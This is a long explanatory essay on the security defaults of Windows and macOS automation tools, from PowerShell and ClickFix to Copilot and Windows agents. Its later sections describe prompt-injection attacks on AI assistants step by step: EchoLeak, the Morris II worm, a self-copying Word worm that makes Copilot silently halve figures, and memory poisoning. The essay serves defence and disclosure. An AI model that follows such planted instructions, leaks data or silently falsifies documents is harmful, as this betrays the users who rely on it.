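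Users complained that all this made PowerShell harder to use than VBScript. Lee Holmes, one of its developers, replied that running scripts on a double-click was a flaw in VBScript. When Melissa and ILOVEYOU spread, many people did not know that a script could do as much as a program. Holmes (2009) wrote in *Why So Secure?* that the team was concerned about PowerShell becoming "the entry point for an attack, not the means" of carrying it out.

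The Restricted policy mainly protected people who would never use PowerShell. According to Microsoft's *Building on PowerShell* (2010), many home users had never used VBScript but still caught VBScript viruses through email. People who needed scripts could loosen the policy. Exchange, Microsoft's mail server, switched it to RemoteSigned during installation because nearly all its administrators would run scripts. Microsoft feared that some of them would otherwise choose a needlessly lax setting just to get rid of the error message.

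PowerShell restricted script files by default from the start, so for these files there is no delay to measure before Microsoft made the default safe. Microsoft thus avoided the mistake it had made with Outlook's programming interface, which was on for everyone whether they needed it or not.

### Not a security boundary

Microsoft acknowledged early on that the execution policy is easy to get around. Its *PowerShell’s Security Guiding Principles* (2008), also by Holmes, compares the policy to a seatbelt, which the wearer can always take off. A user, or any program running on her behalf, can type a script's commands by hand, paste them into the PowerShell window, or start PowerShell with an option that ignores the policy. Holmes did not consider this a bug, because malicious code that can start PowerShell "already has control of the machine."

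Microsoft's current *Security features* documentation classifies the execution policy as "defense-in-depth", a weaker category than features that build on security boundaries to give robust protection. It describes a security boundary as a separation between code and data with different levels of trust. Microsoft intends to fix reported flaws in the features that build on these boundaries. Bypassing a defense-in-depth feature is not a direct risk by itself, because an attacker would also need to break a security boundary or trick the user.

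The argument resembles Shostack's explanation of why AutoRun was not a vulnerability. It is more convincing here because the policy does stop the attack it was designed for, in which a user double-clicks a stranger's script and it runs. But companies that expected the policy to keep malware from using PowerShell had misunderstood it.

### Attackers with a foothold

In 2010 Holmes thought PowerShell's restrictions would send attackers to ordinary programs or other scripting languages. He reasoned that, to an attacker, a computer whose owner had never used PowerShell was the same as one without it. This was true only for attackers trying to get in with a script file. PowerShell came with Windows 7 and later, and any program already running could give it commands.

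In many Office downloaders of the 2010s, a macro started PowerShell in a hidden window and passed it the command to fetch the malware. The attacker didn't need a script file, so it didn't matter what double-clicking one would do, and PowerShell's Restricted policy allowed single commands.

Symantec's December 2016 white paper, *The Increased Use of PowerShell in Attacks*, explains why PowerShell appealed to attackers. It was already on the computer, could run code in memory without saving it to disk, and left few traces by default. Administrators used it every day, so an attacker's commands looked like ordinary work. Security specialists call this use of existing tools "living off the land". Some malware tried to download PowerShell if the computer didn't have it.

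The paper is best known for finding that 95.4% of the 49,127 PowerShell scripts sent to one of Symantec's malware-analysis systems in 2016 were malicious. People presumably sent the scripts because they looked suspicious, so the figure is weak evidence about PowerShell scripts in general. The growth in submissions is more informative, although two malware families accounted for most of it. The system received 14 times as many samples in the second quarter of 2016 as in the first, and 22 times as many in the third as in the second. Symantec later reported that the number of computers on which it blocked malicious PowerShell activity rose 661% between the second half of 2017 and the first half of 2018.

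### Logging and scanning scripts as they run

Microsoft could not take PowerShell away from attackers without taking it away from administrators, so it tried to make their activity visible. Microsoft's *PowerShell ♥ the Blue Team* (2015) announced two main changes, one to logging and one to antivirus scanning. (A blue team defends a network in a security exercise.)

Both addressed the problem of disguised scripts. An attacker can encrypt the harmful part of a script and add a few lines that decrypt it, so antivirus software scanning the file finds only gibberish. But PowerShell has to decrypt the text before it can run it. With the new logging on, PowerShell records each block of code as it processes it, including code that another block produced. In Microsoft's example, the log first shows the decryption routine and the scrambled text, then the hidden command in plain form.

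The other change, the Antimalware Scan Interface (AMSI), came with Windows 10. PowerShell uses it to pass code, even code typed by hand, to the computer's antivirus program before running it. Attackers have found ways to switch AMSI off from inside PowerShell, but the code that does this often has to pass through the scanner first, according to *PowerShell* by Red Canary, a company that monitors its customers' computers for attacks.

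Full logging was off by default. Microsoft realised that most companies would discover they needed it only after an attack, so PowerShell automatically records blocks of code containing terms that are common in malicious scripts. Logging also creates a risk, because a complete record of an administrator's scripts may include passwords. Windows 10 added a way to encrypt the logs.

Symantec found that in 2016 only 8% of the active malware families using PowerShell disguised their code, probably because so few organisations were monitoring PowerShell. For most victims, turning on the logs and reading them would have helped more than getting better at decoding disguised code.

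### Keep PowerShell, but configure it

In June 2022, the US National Security Agency and three other agencies from the United States, New Zealand and Britain advised against removing PowerShell. Some security advisers had wanted to get rid of it, as others had wanted to get rid of Windows Script Host after ILOVEYOU. The agencies' *Keeping PowerShell* (2022) warns that blocking PowerShell would stop parts of Windows from working properly and deprive defenders of a tool they use to investigate attacks.

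The agencies recommended several changes instead:

- Turn on full logging, which was still off by default seven years after Microsoft introduced it.
- Remove version 2 of PowerShell, which Windows kept for old scripts. It lacks the newer protections, and an attacker could ask for it by number.
- Limit which computers can send PowerShell commands over the network.
- Use Windows' application controls to approve the programs and scripts that may run. PowerShell then puts everything else in a restricted mode with fewer functions.

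Red Canary considers a strong application-control policy the most effective protection against PowerShell abuse. It takes a lot of work, because someone has to draw up a list of what staff may run and keep it up to date. Small firms and home users are unlikely to do that work.

Attackers have kept using PowerShell. Red Canary's *2026 Threat Detection Report* (2026) ranks it as the second most common technique in the company's 2025 detections, appearing in 1,054 threats and affecting 19.6% of customers. The report covers only threats that customers' other defences had failed to prevent, so we can't tell from these figures how many attacks logging and scanning stopped.

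### AppleScript and consent for each pair of apps

Apple's main automation language, AppleScript, lets one application control another. A script might get a list of addresses from Contacts and have Mail send an email to each one. The script does this by sending Apple events, which are messages that request an action or data from an application.

For many years macOS carried out these requests without asking the user. Scripting OS X's *Avoiding AppleScript Security and Privacy Requests* (2020) explains that until macOS High Sierra, any app outside a sandbox could collect private data from other apps this way, or send email in the user's name. Programs could do much the same with Outlook until June 2000. Apple probably felt less pressure to act because no Mac worm had caused nearly as much damage as ILOVEYOU.

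In 2018 Apple released macOS Mojave, which asks the user for approval the first time one app tries to control another. Each approval covers only those two apps, so an app approved to control Mail must ask again before controlling Contacts. Users can review their decisions in the system settings, and company administrators can approve pairs of apps in advance.

The Eclectic Light Company's *Privacy + Scripting = Problems* (September 2018) pointed out that a developer could supply only one explanation per app. The same text appeared in every dialog, regardless of which other app the developer's app wanted to control or why. Users therefore had to decide without knowing what a particular request was for.

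Once a user lets one app control another, macOS generally doesn't show the prompt again for that pair, according to Mac OS X Automation, a site for people who write automation scripts. Apple's prompts interrupt people less than those in Outlook's 2000 update did, so users have fewer chances to get used to clicking through them. But the permission covers the pair of apps, not a particular task, so a program that gets it for a legitimate purpose can later use it for something else.

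Malware can also get access by asking the user for it. Atomic Stealer, which criminals have sold since 2023, uses AppleScript to display a window that looks like a macOS request for the user's login password. With that password, it can get other passwords saved on the Mac. If it then tries to collect documents by controlling Finder, the Mac's file manager, macOS may ask the victim for permission, but someone who thinks she is installing a useful program has little reason to refuse.

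### Power Automate and an attacker's account

Windows 11 includes an automation tool called Power Automate. Microsoft's *Get started with Power Automate in Windows 11* describes more than 400 ready-made actions and a recorder that captures mouse clicks and keystrokes, like Excel's recorder but for almost any program. A company can manage its automated tasks from Microsoft's cloud, which sends them to employees' computers and reports the results.

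On 13 August 2022, at the DEF CON hacker conference, Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity showed how an attacker could use this system to control someone else's computer. WIRED (2022) describes the steps:

1. The attacker gains access to the computer by other means, such as a phishing email.
2. He sets up his own business account, or tenant, in Microsoft's cloud.
3. He runs a command on the victim's computer that registers it with his tenant.
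4. He sends tasks from the tenant, and Power Automate carries them out on the victim's computer.

Bargury's demonstrations included installing ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, and stealing the tokens that keep a user logged in to online services. The attacker needed no malware to stay in control, because Microsoft had written and signed the software that received his instructions. This would make the attack hard to detect.

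Microsoft replied that the technique relied on "a hypothetical scenario where a system is already compromised" and could not be used to break into an updated computer with antivirus protection. It added that administrators could restrict Power Automate by changing the Windows registry. Holmes had used the same reasoning for PowerShell. Microsoft was right that Bargury had not found a way to break in, but attackers had already shown with PowerShell how useful a trusted tool is once they are inside.

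About seven months later, Microsoft changed the default. From version 2.24, users without administrator rights can no longer register a computer with an outside tenant if the computer is already registered elsewhere or belongs to a company network. Zenity, which sells security for this kind of software, called the change "a correct walkback" of Microsoft's first response. It noted that anyone with administrator rights on the computer could still get around the restriction. However, Microsoft lets companies turn off that exception or limit registration to approved tenants.

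WIRED also describes an earlier attack on a Microsoft customer that the restriction would not have stopped. In early 2020, Microsoft's investigators found six groups of hackers inside one company's network. One group was automating the theft of search results with the company's own copy of Microsoft Flow, as Power Automate was previously called, so it did not need to register anything with an outside account.

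### ClickFix

All these defaults assume that an attacker has to get a file or program onto the computer before he can run commands there. In a ClickFix attack, he persuades the user to enter the commands herself. A web page displays a fake error message, perhaps about a document or a video call, with instructions to fix the problem by copying a command, often for PowerShell, and running it. The command downloads malware.

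A user who pastes a command into PowerShell hasn't opened an attachment, so Outlook has nothing to block. Office's macro block doesn't apply either. She hasn't downloaded a script that would carry the Mark of the Web or open in Notepad. PowerShell's execution policy allows single commands, and in 2008 Holmes listed pasting a script into the window among the things users would always be free to do. AMSI still scans what she pastes, but an attacker can keep changing the command until antivirus software fails to detect it.

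The security company ESET recorded an increase of more than 500% in ClickFix attacks in the first half of 2025, which made ClickFix the second most common attack method after phishing, according to Help Net Security's *Apple counters ClickFix attacks with macOS Terminal warning*. The percentage is so large partly because the trick was still fairly new. In Red Canary's results for the whole of 2025, "malicious copy and paste" entered the ten most common techniques for the first time, and most of the ten most common threats used it at some point in the year (Matt, 2026, *AI and browser threats stand out in the 2026 Threat Detection Report*).

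Attackers first used ClickFix on Windows and later adapted it for Macs, where victims paste the command into Terminal, Apple's app for typing commands. In February 2026, researchers at Moonlock Lab found malicious instructions on a public page made with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. An advertisement at the top of Google's results for common Mac questions led people to the page, and more than 15,000 people had seen the page. Objective-See, an independent Mac security site, reports that the command installed MacSync, which steals data. Moonlock found the same attack in an article impersonating Apple's support team.

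Apple responded in March 2026 by adding a warning to macOS 26.4. When someone pastes a suspicious command into Terminal from a web browser or another app, macOS blocks the paste and displays a message that begins "Possible malware, Paste blocked." Malwarebytes' *New macOS security feature will alert users about possible ClickFix attacks* (2026) quotes the rest, a warning that scammers often give such instructions through websites, chat agents or phone calls. Moonlock's *Apple explains why macOS 26 blocks pasted Terminal commands* (2026) reports that the feature is on by default.

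Apple's macOS ClickFix warning describes the trick while the scammer is trying it, an advantage over Word 97's macro warning, which advised people to go ahead if they trusted the source. A Tom's Guide reviewer tested the warning in *I put Apple’s new macOS ClickFix warnings to the test*, found that it worked and wanted the same for Windows.

Attackers took less than a month to find a way around Apple's Terminal paste warning. *ClickFix malware authors already bypassing Apple’s new Terminal paste warning*, published by 9to5Mac on 18 April, reports that the security company Jamf had found a version of the attack that avoids Terminal. A fake web page opens Script Editor, Apple's program for writing AppleScript, with the malicious code already filled in. The victim doesn't have to paste anything, so the warning doesn't appear. If she runs the script, it downloads malware such as Atomic Stealer.

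## Microsoft 365 Copilot and instructions hidden in documents

A ClickFix attacker has to trick the user into carrying out his instructions, but with prompt injection he only has to get her AI assistant to follow them. Microsoft 365 Copilot is an attractive target because it works inside Word, Outlook, Excel, PowerPoint and Teams, where people read much of what strangers send them. The Next Web's *A hidden line in a Word doc can rewrite your numbers* reports that Microsoft had more than 30 million paid Copilot seats by the summer of 2026.

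### How a stranger's email reaches the model

The language model behind Copilot was not trained on a company's private files, so Copilot has to look things up. According to *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), when an employee asks about a project, Copilot searches her mailbox, OneDrive files and Teams chats, and the company's SharePoint sites. It puts the passages that seem relevant, her question and Microsoft's instructions into the model's context window, which is the text the model works from when it writes an answer. Engineers call this method retrieval-augmented generation.

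Copilot searches only what an employee is allowed to see, so she can't use it to read her manager's mail. But anyone who knows her address can email her, so an outsider without access to the company's Copilot can supply some of the text it answers from. Once that text is in the context window, the model can't reliably distinguish text it should summarise from commands it should follow.

### EchoLeak

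In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security found that they could steal data from Copilot by sending an employee one email. They named the flaw EchoLeak, and it has the catalogue number CVE-2025-32711. Ravia, who worked at Aim, sets out the attack:

1. The attacker sends a message that reads like office guidance for a human reader. It never mentions AI, so Microsoft's filter for prompt injection lets it through.
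2. The employee later asks Copilot a question, and Copilot retrieves the message as source material. The researchers made this likelier by writing a long email with sections on common topics, such as staff onboarding and leave, and repeating the instructions in each one.
3. Following the instructions, Copilot picks out the most sensitive information in its context window. It adds this to the web address of an image on the attacker's server and includes the image in its answer.
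4. The employee's browser tries to load the image, and the request delivers the information to the attacker.

Microsoft had two defenses against the last steps. Copilot removed outside links from its answers, but it missed links written in a less common notation. The browser could load images only from a list of approved sites, but one of these was a Teams service that would fetch any address it received. The stolen data left through Microsoft's own server, which makes the Teams service a confused deputy much like Hardy's compiler. The email also asked the reader never to refer to it, supposedly for compliance reasons, so Copilot didn't cite it as a source.

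An attacker could get anything in the context window, including the conversation so far and any emails or files Copilot had retrieved. How much the attacker got depended largely on what the employee had asked about.

The researchers called EchoLeak a "zero-click" attack because the employee didn't have to open the email or follow a link, whereas Melissa needed someone to open an attachment. The employee did have to use Copilot. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, writes that Copilot scans email in the background, but Ravia describes it retrieving the message in response to a question, as do Reddy and Gujral (2025) in *EchoLeak*, a case study based on public reports. The need for a question is a weak safeguard, since people have Copilot to ask it questions.

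Microsoft tried to fix the flaw in April 2025, found related problems in May and deployed a full fix on its servers that month. It published an advisory on 11 June, the day Aim disclosed the attack. Adir Gruss, a cofounder of Aim, told Goldman that Microsoft had taken unusually long, partly because its teams had to learn about a new kind of vulnerability. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft said that no customers had been affected, and GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, lists no known exploitation.

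Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so the fix reached every customer without anyone installing it, whereas the 2022 macro block took months to reach businesses on slower update schedules. But Ravia knew of no administrator setting that customers could have used to stop the attack before the fix.

According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft's changes included stripping the less common links and embedded images from outside content. Such measures make it harder for data to leave, but they don't stop a model from following a stranger's instructions, and researchers have since found other ways to get data out. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes a later attack on Copilot, since patched, that sent data out in a request for a font. Other companies' assistants had the same weakness. In an attack called ShadowLeak, which OpenAI fixed in August 2025, a hidden passage in an email made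 ChatGPT's research agent search the user's Gmail and send what it found to an outside address. That request came from the agent's servers, so security software on the user's computer might not have detected it.

### Morris II and promptware

EchoLeak stole data but did not spread. In 2024, researchers had already shown that a prompt could do both by building an experimental worm for AI email assistants. They named it Morris II, after the worm that disrupted the early internet in 1988.

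Morris II began with an email that used role-play to get an assistant to follow its instructions. The email stayed in the victim's archive. When she later asked the assistant to draft a message, it could retrieve that email, copy the instructions into the draft and add private information from her mailbox. Once she sent the draft, the recipient's assistant could do the same. This version of Morris II spread only when victims sent messages, whereas ILOVEYOU sent itself through Outlook as soon as someone opened it.

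Some researchers use the name "promptware" for prompts that behave like malware by abusing an AI application's permissions. In January 2026, *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) divided promptware attacks into seven stages. Schneier on Security's *The Promptware Kill Chain*, an essay by the paper's authors, explains them:

| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| Initial access | The attacker's instructions enter the context window |
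| Privilege escalation | They get the model to do things its training should make it refuse |
| Reconnaissance | The model reveals which data and tools it can reach |
| Persistence | The instructions stay in the assistant's memory or in files it will read again |
| Command and control | The assistant fetches new instructions from the attacker |
| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other people, programs or devices |
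| Actions on objective | The attacker gets what he wanted, such as data or money |

Few attacks go through every stage. Morris II, for example, did not demonstrate reconnaissance or command and control, and the paper acknowledges that attackers may skip or merge stages. The second stage is the least convincing as a general requirement. EchoLeak's email was phrased as an ordinary business request and did not have to override Copilot's safety training. The attack worked because a message from outside the company could direct how Copilot used information from inside it.

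The essay argues that prompt injection can't be fixed in current language models. It recommends that companies assume hostile text will get in and concentrate on preventing the later stages of an attack. Microsoft largely did this with EchoLeak by making it harder for data to leave. This approach would be more difficult with an attack that needs no connection to the outside world.

### The Word worm

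On 28 July 2026, the Norwegian data scientist Håkon Måløy published such an attack on his blog, in En Klype Salt's *Context Collapse, Part 3* (2026). He showed that hidden text in a Word document could make Copilot falsify a report and copy the hidden text into it. He did not publish the exact wording, but explained the process in general terms:

1. The attacker writes instructions in small white type on a white page and shares the document.
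2. Someone uses Copilot in Word to draft or edit a report, with that document as source material.
3. Copilot discards the formatting before passing the text to the model, so the model reads what the user cannot see.
4. Copilot changes the report. In the demonstration, it halved every financial figure.
5. It adds the instructions to the end of the report, again in white. The prompt presented this as a way of keeping track of sources.
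6. A colleague uses the finished report as source material for another one, and the process repeats.

In a mode called Work IQ, Copilot searches the user's OneDrive for relevant files and can select the infected document without the user choosing it, according to TechRadar's *Expert warns this dangerous Microsoft Word worm can burrow into Copilot*. Copilot did not tell the user about the altered figures or the hidden text.

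Måløy imagines an employee who downloads a market analysis from a trusted website that an attacker has broken into. She uses it in a financial report and shares the report with colleagues. After that, the attack doesn't depend on the website or the original file. Malwarebytes' *Hidden prompt turns Microsoft Copilot into an AI worm* (2026) notes that the source is difficult to trace because legitimate users create all the later copies.

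The worm copies itself again only when someone has Copilot read an infected document during another drafting or editing task. Smith, in *Copilot Word AI Worm Can Spread Hidden Prompts Between Documents*, notes that Måløy's test did not show infection from merely receiving or opening a file. Smith also found no evidence in Måløy's report that anyone had used the technique against a real organisation. Simon Willison, a programmer who has followed prompt injection closely, had often seen white text aimed at AI systems, for example in job applications. But he wrote in *AI Worming through Word* (2026) that this was the first he had seen that was designed to copy itself.

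### Two fixes in 144 days

Måløy gave Microsoft 90 days before he would publish and extended the period twice, to 144 days. During that time Microsoft made two fixes:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 March | Måløy reports the attack, with videos and the exact prompts |
| 31 March | Microsoft confirms it |
| 3 April | First fix: a redesigned feature called Edit with Copilot |
| 9 April | Måløy finds that his original wording no longer works, but that a new prompt does |
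| 8 June | Microsoft asks him to wait until 15 July |
| 14 July | Second fix: Microsoft moves Copilot in Word to a newer model, GPT-5.5 |
| 15 July | Måløy reproduces the worm on GPT-5.6, then the latest model available |
| 28 July | Måløy publishes, with the attack still working |

Måløy confirmed that the first fix stopped one version of the attack, and he got around it the same day. The second fix relied on a better model to resist the instructions. Neither fix prevented hidden text in a source document from changing the new document and copying itself there. Måløy published anyway because companies could not take precautions against a risk they had never heard of.

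Microsoft told The Register, in a statement that TechRadar reproduces, "We have addressed the findings reported by the researcher". It said it used safeguards at several points and was continuing to strengthen them. The statement is hard to reconcile with Måløy's result unless "the findings" means the specific prompts he reported. Microsoft had blocked those prompts, but a company worried about its financial reports also needs protection against reworded versions.

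Måløy doubts that a filter can solve the problem. A model has to read a document to judge whether it is hostile, and by then the document is already influencing the judgement. In his words, "the content being inspected participates in the act of inspection." A second model could check the text first, but it would need to be about as capable as the model it protected, and an attacker could try to mislead it the same way.

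Removing white text before it reaches the model would stop this demonstration, but not an attacker who wrote instructions in ordinary type and made them look like office guidance, as the EchoLeak researchers did.

For now, users have to do much of the work of guarding against hidden instructions. Microsoft and Måløy advise them to be wary of documents from outside and to review what Copilot produces. According to Smith, Word's Document Inspector won't find white text on a white page. Smith suggests making a copy of the document and setting all its text to the automatic colour. Reviewing the output is harder, because a report with every figure halved may still look consistent, and the reader has to compare it with the original accounts to notice. People who don't need Copilot can turn it off in Word's options.

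### A macro virus without the macro

Måløy's worm resembles Concept, the first widespread Word macro virus, in how it travels. The differences lie mostly in what happens on each computer:

| Link in the chain | Concept, 1995 | Copilot worm, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Carrier | Macros in a Word document | Hidden sentences in a Word document |
| Trigger | The user opens the document | Copilot uses the document as source material |
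| What carries out the instructions | Word's macro language | A language model |
| Foothold | Word's global template | None beyond the documents themselves |
| Copying | A macro adds the virus when the user saves a document with Save As | Copilot writes the instructions into the document it is drafting or editing |
| Route to the next victim | People exchange documents | People exchange documents |
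| Damage | None intended | Altered figures |

The Copilot worm should spread more slowly than Concept because it has no equivalent of the infected global template. Once Concept was in that template, it could infect documents unrelated to the one it came from, whereas the Copilot worm can infect a new document only if Copilot worked from an infected one. A language model may also ignore the hidden text or fail to copy it accurately. Måløy showed that the full chain worked but published no success rate, so nobody can estimate how far the worm would spread through a real company.

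In other respects, the Copilot worm is harder to stop than Concept. Antivirus companies could identify Concept by its code, but the worm's instructions can be worded in many different ways, and Måløy got past Microsoft's first fix just by writing a new prompt. Microsoft's block on macros from the internet doesn't stop the worm either, because its documents contain no macros.

A macro virus could do much more damage to the computer itself than the hidden text in Måløy's demonstration, where Copilot only edited documents. The same kind of text could do more if the agent reading it were able to run commands.

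### Companies that plant recommendations

Many assistants now have a memory that could give attackers the foothold the Word worm lacked. Copilot can save facts about a user's preferences and projects and use them in later conversations. A planted entry could therefore affect answers unrelated to the page or file it came from.

According to iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm*, Måløy demonstrated in June 2026 that a malicious web page could make Copilot save an unwanted memory when a user asked it to summarise the page. The memory persisted across sessions until the user deleted it. Microsoft fixed that flaw automatically for all customers. Måløy also found that outside emails could manipulate Copilot in Outlook, but the fix for that flaw works only if the customer's mail system is set to flag external senders.

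By then, ordinary businesses were already trying to plant memories in AI assistants. In February 2026 Microsoft reported that some websites had "Summarize with AI" buttons that opened the visitor's assistant with a request already filled in. The request was to summarize the page, and also to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it in future.

Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies. The companies were in fields including finance, health and law, and one sold security products. Some prompts were meant to make the assistant store whole passages of advertising. Much of this came from free tools that generated the buttons and were promoted as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

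This is better evidence of use outside the laboratory than EchoLeak or the Word worm, but it counts only attempts. Microsoft did not measure how many succeeded, though it found that results varied between assistants and over time, and that some tricks no longer worked on Copilot. The method is also cruder than hiding text in a document. It is closer to ClickFix, because the visitor has to click a button, which submits the company's words as if she had typed them.

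Microsoft compares the practice to adware, which installs itself without clear consent and shows advertisements. The companies were looking for customers, but a criminal could use the same buttons to promote a fraudulent investment site. Microsoft's *Guarding AI memory* (June 2026) warns that a planted memory can influence an assistant after the original context is gone, when the user is less likely to be on guard. Users can inspect and delete saved memories in Copilot's settings, but they may not think to look there.

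## Windows agent features that ship switched off

In Måløy's demonstration, Copilot could change only Word documents. Copilot Actions, an experimental agent that Microsoft announced for Windows 11 in October 2025, can operate other programs. It looks at the screen and clicks, types and scrolls as a person would. Microsoft's *Copilot on Windows* (2025) suggests using it to sort holiday photos, tidy the Downloads folder or extract information from a PDF. On 17 November 2025, Microsoft began offering it to Windows Insiders (volunteers who test early versions of Windows) outside the European Economic Area.

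Microsoft restricted this agent before releasing it and left it off by default. It could have run the agent with all the user's permissions, the way Excel runs a macro.

### A separate account and desktop

Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) describes a Windows setting, "Experimental agentic features", that is off by default. Windows creates no accounts for agents until the setting is turned on. Only an administrator can do this, and the change applies to everyone who uses the computer. This requirement lets an IT department control the setting on its staff's PCs, but it is less of an obstacle at home, where the owner is usually the administrator.

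Once the setting is on, each agent gets its own Windows account. Macros run with the user's access token, but an agent's programs run with the agent's own, so Windows can deny them files that the user can open. The account has no administrator rights and can't access most of the user's profile, the folders that hold the user's files and program data. Windows Latest points out that this should keep agents away from stored passwords.

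The agent works in a separate Windows session with its own desktop, which Microsoft calls an agent workspace. The user can do other things while it runs. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) explains that the session also has its own clipboard and input. This makes it harder for a hijacked agent to read what the user has copied, put a fake window on her screen or type into her programs.

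Microsoft also requires a trusted signature on any agent that integrates with Windows, so that it can block malicious agents. This requirement has the same limit as Authenticode, the signature system for ActiveX controls. It does not stop prompt injection, because the agent in such an attack is not malicious and the hostile text needs no signature.

The last part is a record of what the agent did, which helps a company work out what happened but doesn't prevent it. Microsoft's principles call for a log that shows whether anyone has tampered with it. In *Ignite 2025* (2025), Microsoft promised administrators a list of events such as errors and the tools an agent used.

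Microsoft made a stronger commitment to the workspace than to PowerShell's execution policy. It said the workspace was built on recognised security boundaries, which it would defend under its usual rules for fixing flaws. If an agent escapes the workspace, Microsoft should therefore treat the escape as a vulnerability rather than as intended behaviour.

### The warning and what it covers

In its October announcement, Microsoft warned of "cross-prompt injection", its name for prompt injection through documents or on-screen content. It said planted content could override an agent's instructions and lead to "data exfiltration or malware installation". The warning got much more attention a month later, when it appeared in a help page for the new setting. Windows Central's *Microsoft has issued an urgent warning to Windows 11 users* quotes a sentence telling people to "only enable this feature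 if you understand the security implications". By December the page had a milder recommendation to read about the implications.

The warning about Windows agent features was much better than Word 97's macro warning, because Microsoft described the attack and its consequences before the feature was in general use. But the administrator who turns on the setting decides for everyone else on the computer, and those users may never read the warning.

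The separate account doesn't remove the danger, because an agent that tidies files has to be able to read and change them. Agents can get read and write access to the Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos folders. In the first preview, users could keep agents out of these folders only by turning the whole setting off. Microsoft changed this in preview versions from December 2025, and Windows now prompts the user for consent by default when an agent requests files in these folders. The user can choose "Allow always", "Ask every time" or "Never allow" for each agent.

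Each choice applies to all six folders, so a user who wants help with one PDF in Downloads also gives the agent access to her Documents folder. Hardy's capabilities would be narrower, since each one grants access to a single file.

Suppose the PDF contains planted instructions and the agent follows them. It can read her tax returns, though not the passwords saved in her browser. Microsoft suggests using the agent for tasks such as sending emails and booking tickets, so it needs some way to send information out. It could also falsify or delete documents, or add the planted instructions to other files, as the Word worm did. If it left a malicious shortcut on her desktop and she double-clicked it, the shortcut would run under her account, outside the agent's restrictions.

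Copilot Actions may ask for approval before a sensitive step, and the user can watch it work or take over. But part of an agent's appeal is that the user can do something else while it runs. Microsoft also promises to defend the boundary of the agent's workspace, but that promise doesn't cover an agent that emails out a file it had permission to read, because the agent hasn't crossed the boundary.

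### What had left preview by December 2026

A little over a year after the announcement, the protections had progressed further than the agent they were built for:

| Feature | Stage | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot Actions on local files, with agent workspace | Preview | Off until an administrator turns on the setting |
| Agent connectors | Preview | Off under the same setting |
| Microsoft Execution Containers | Generally available since October 2026 | Developers and administrators decide whether to use them |
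| Copilot Cowork | Generally available since June 2026; preview for personal accounts | Asks before writing files |
| Autopilot, an agent that works while the user is away | Early access | Not available to most users |

Microsoft's help page still described Copilot Actions and the workspace as previews in June 2026, and the company does not appear to have announced a general release since. The annual Windows update that autumn didn't turn them on. Microsoft's *What's new in Windows 11, version 26H2 for IT pros* (2026) lists settings backup, taskbar shortcuts and File Explorer improvements as the features enabled by default on company computers.

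Execution containers are sandboxes for agents and the code they write. A developer or administrator lists the files and network addresses an agent may use, and Windows enforces the list regardless of the model's output. The agent can't add to the list. *Microsoft Execution Containers*, the company's announcement, gives the example of a coding agent updating a website. The agent may need to read the live server's configuration to understand how the site works. If it tries to change the configuration as the quickest way to finish, the container is meant to block the change.

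The limit on network addresses helps prevent leaks, because an agent that has read a private file can send it only to allowed addresses. It isn't a complete defence, since EchoLeak got data out of Copilot through an approved site. Microsoft also plans a stronger container, based on small virtual machines, because research shows that language models are getting better at escaping from sandboxes.

Copilot Cowork, which creates documents, sends email and manages files, relies more on approval. According to *Enable or Disable Copilot Cowork to Automatically Take Actions in Copilot app*, users can let it do some things without approval, such as opening tabs and using web pages, but it still needs approval before it sends an email, deletes a file or buys something. Autopilot is further from general use. Office Watch's *Microsoft Ignite 2026* (2026) lists it among the features that in November needed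 Microsoft's early-access programme, an extra licence or both.

### How other companies' agents connect

Agents from other companies can reach files and programs through agent connectors. These use the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. A connection works as follows:

1. A developer writes a connector, signs it, declares the minimum access it needs and registers it in a directory on the computer.
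2. An agent searches the directory for a connector that can do what it needs, such as finding files.
3. Windows asks for the user's consent the first time the agent wants to use her files or an app.
4. A Windows component checks the identity of the agent, applies any restrictions and logs the request.
5. The connector carries out the request in a contained environment, under an account separate from the user's.

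In Microsoft's example, Anthropic's Claude could use the File Explorer connector to find meeting notes and write a project summary to send through Outlook. Access to both private files and outgoing mail would also be useful to an attacker. Microsoft released connectors to Insiders in public preview in December 2025 (Microsoft, 2025), and its documentation still marked them as prerelease in May 2026.

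A company can also write an agent as an ordinary program that doesn't use connectors. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* says that coding agents run in the user's own session and that containers are available for their commands. GitHub's command-line agent and OpenClaw, a personal assistant, already use the containers, but the developer or the customer decides whether to adopt them. In late November 2026 Microsoft was still promising that Entra, its identity service, would help companies distinguish a coding agent's actions from its user's. Copilot Actions had offered that distinction since its first preview through the separate account.

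### The Recall reversal

Microsoft had recently learned from Recall how people could react to an intrusive AI feature with a looser default. Recall takes frequent screenshots and stores them so that users can search for something they saw earlier. Microsoft announced it in May 2024 and planned to turn it on by default on a new line of PCs. According to Windows Latest, security researchers, privacy advocates and ordinary users all objected to keeping such a record on the disk.

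In June 2024, before the planned release, Microsoft said Recall would stay off unless the user turned it on. It then postponed the feature to work on its security. TechSpot reports that Recall reached compatible PCs in April 2025, after Microsoft said it had dealt with the privacy concerns.

Microsoft changed Recall's default within weeks, with no known attack on the public, whereas malware had spread through AutoRun for years before Microsoft restricted it. One reason is that nobody depended on Recall yet. Outlook's restrictions had angered customers in 2000 by breaking their software, but Recall's critics wanted a stricter default, which Microsoft could adopt without disrupting anyone's work.

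The change didn't restore trust. The messaging app Signal and the web browser Brave were still blocking Recall in late 2025. In early 2026, Windows Central, citing its sources, reported that Microsoft thought Recall had failed in its current form.

### Caution or a first stage

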